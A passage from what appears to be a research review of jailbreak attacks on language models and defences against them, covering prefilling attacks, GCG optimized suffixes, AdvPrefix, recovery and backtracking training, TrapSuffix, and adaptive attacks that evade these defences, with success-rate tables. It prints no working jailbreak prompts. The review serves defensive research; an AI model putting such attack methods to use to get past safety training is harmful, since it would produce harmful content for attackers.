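Qi and colleagues also measured how the length of the prefilled text affects the success rate. They prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the opening tokens of harmful answers that a jailbroken model had written. The success rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, so most of the effect came from the first five tokens. If the same holds for AdvPrefix, length alone would explain only a modest gain, and using text from a real answer instead of restating the request may matter more. The experiment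 doesn't test this because it had no restated-request prefix for comparison.

### Training models to recover

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples together with ordinary instructions. The refusal came at the start half the time, and otherwise after 1 to 100 harmful tokens.

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) taught models to emit a special reset token after an unsafe opening and start again. The provider's software then deletes everything before the token. After only being shown examples, the models rarely used the token. After preference training, which presents pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely, they used it on about half of the safety prompts or more.

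Both methods worked better against prefilling than against GCG. In the table, the Llama-2 results come from Qi and colleagues, who tested with 40 prefilled tokens and with GCG on AdvBench. The others come from Zhang and colleagues, who started from base models and compared reset training with ordinary safety training on the same data.

| Model | Prefilling, without recovery training | Prefilling, with it | GCG, without | GCG, with |
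|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.0% | 4.5% | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.0% | 2.6% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.4% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 32.0% |

Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack on their own defence that uses a dynamic target, one that changes during the search. It penalizes the reset token at every position in the target. If the model writes the target and resets anyway, everything it wrote before the reset becomes the new, longer target. This attack succeeded 21.0% of the time on Llama-3 and 27.5% on Gemma-2, about the same as plain GCG. These results are reasonable evidence that recovery training can withstand a changing target, although the attack did not choose targets by how well the model continues from them.

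The reset token protects only models behind an interface that the provider controls. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can't change the token's probability, but anyone running the model themselves could block the token.

Later researchers have mostly tried to make recovery more precise or make it work later in the answer. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that a full reset is wasteful when one bad sentence appears in pages of acceptable text, and trains models to go back only as far as necessary. This can reduce the quality of ordinary answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), a model trained on data generated in that way did significantly worse on a general chat benchmark than a standard instruction-tuned model.

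*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses unsafe text at each token position. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression score was 9.0 with its staged training, up from 3.3 with standard preference training, and the models resisted prefilling better. Because the unsafe answers in this measurement resembled the training data, the result shows that suppression extends further into an answer, but not that it covers unfamiliar openings.

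A model that fails to recover from an unfamiliar prefix may still detect that the text it is continuing is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into the middle of an answer. Harmful and harmless answers were much easier to tell apart from the model's internal state at those tokens than from its state at the answer's own words, and the difference became clearer as the answer got longer.

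### What the suffix does besides producing the prefix

Recovery training may be weaker against GCG because an optimized suffix does more than produce the target prefix. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traced how GCG suffixes affect models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. It found that the suffixes act largely through the chat template's formatting tokens, which come between the user's message and the model's answer.

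In a test on 1,000 successful jailbreaks, stopping the template tokens from attending to the suffix made nearly all of the attacks fail. They might have failed simply because the model no longer wrote the agreeable prefix, but blocking the same connection still made most of them fail when the prefix was prefilled. In another test, copying the attention output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one restored the jailbreak in most cases.

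Prefilling succeeded more often with GCG suffixes than with a meaningless suffix. An 80% success rate for a selected prefix therefore can't be due to the prefix alone, and a model that recovers well under plain prefilling may recover less often with an optimized suffix in its context.

### Setting traps for the optimizer

Recovery training changes what a model does after a harmful opening. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead try to disrupt the search for a suffix that produces the opening. They choose 100 "trap" strings that are rare in ordinary text and fine-tune the model so that adding a trap to a suffix slightly improves the attack loss and the gradient favours swaps that add traps.

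The training also keeps the loss for suffixes that contain a trap too high for a reliable jailbreak. It teaches the model to respond to these suffixes with a harmless answer that has no refusal phrase, so an attack that only checks for refusals stops too early. The search should then either get stuck or end with a trapped suffix, which the defender can detect.

Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three models with 100 requests each. They report an average success rate below 0.01% in the abstract, but in the results the rate is a fraction, 0.01, which is 1%. This figure also leaves out every successful jailbreak whose suffix contained a trap. With those included, the attacks succeeded 124 times in 1,500 attempts, or about 8%, which is still much lower than the 53% without the defence. The defence might do worse on new requests, though, because the training requests came from the same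 100-request benchmark.

None of the five attacks used selected prefixes or dynamic targets. The closest was Yang and colleagues' guided attack with two-token scoring. It accounted for 91 of the 124 jailbreaks, and all 91 contained traps. Because that attack optimizes one prompt for many requests, those successes may come from only a few prompts. The defence traced 18 of the other four attacks' 33 jailbreaks (55%), compared with 88% overall.

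This gap in the testing matters because TrapSuffix reshapes the loss for a particular target, and Du and colleagues' example is the usual agreeable phrase. A different target gives the optimizer a different loss. The traps might still attract the optimizer, but we can't tell from the published results.

### Training on the selected prefixes

Zhu and colleagues suggest using their prefixes for fine-tuning, although they did not test this. The idea is promising because the model fails to recover from the selected prefixes. Recovery training on randomly cut harmful answers already helps a great deal, and concentrating on known failures could make it more efficient. If the rival explanation is right, the training would also need prefixes that go well into the answer, as Qi and colleagues' examples did.

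But an attacker can run AdvPrefix again on the newly trained model. Mazeika and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they trained a model against GCG prompts, because the training helped less against attacks that did not resemble GCG. A fair test would train the model on prefixes for some requests, then rerun the selection on the trained model for other requests and check whether the best new prefixes still work. Testing just the old prefixes would only show whether the model had learned the list. The test should also include full attacks, since a model's ability to recover from prefilling has been a poor predictor of its resistance to optimized suffixes.

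The selected prefixes are also fairly natural openings for the model, so many of them probably resemble the beginnings of harmless answers. Training a model to stop after them could make it abandon those answers too. Qi and colleagues limited this risk by including ordinary instructions in the training, and their model's win rate on a general benchmark fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Training on selected prefixes would need the same check for lost performance, preferably with harmless requests whose answers begin the same way.
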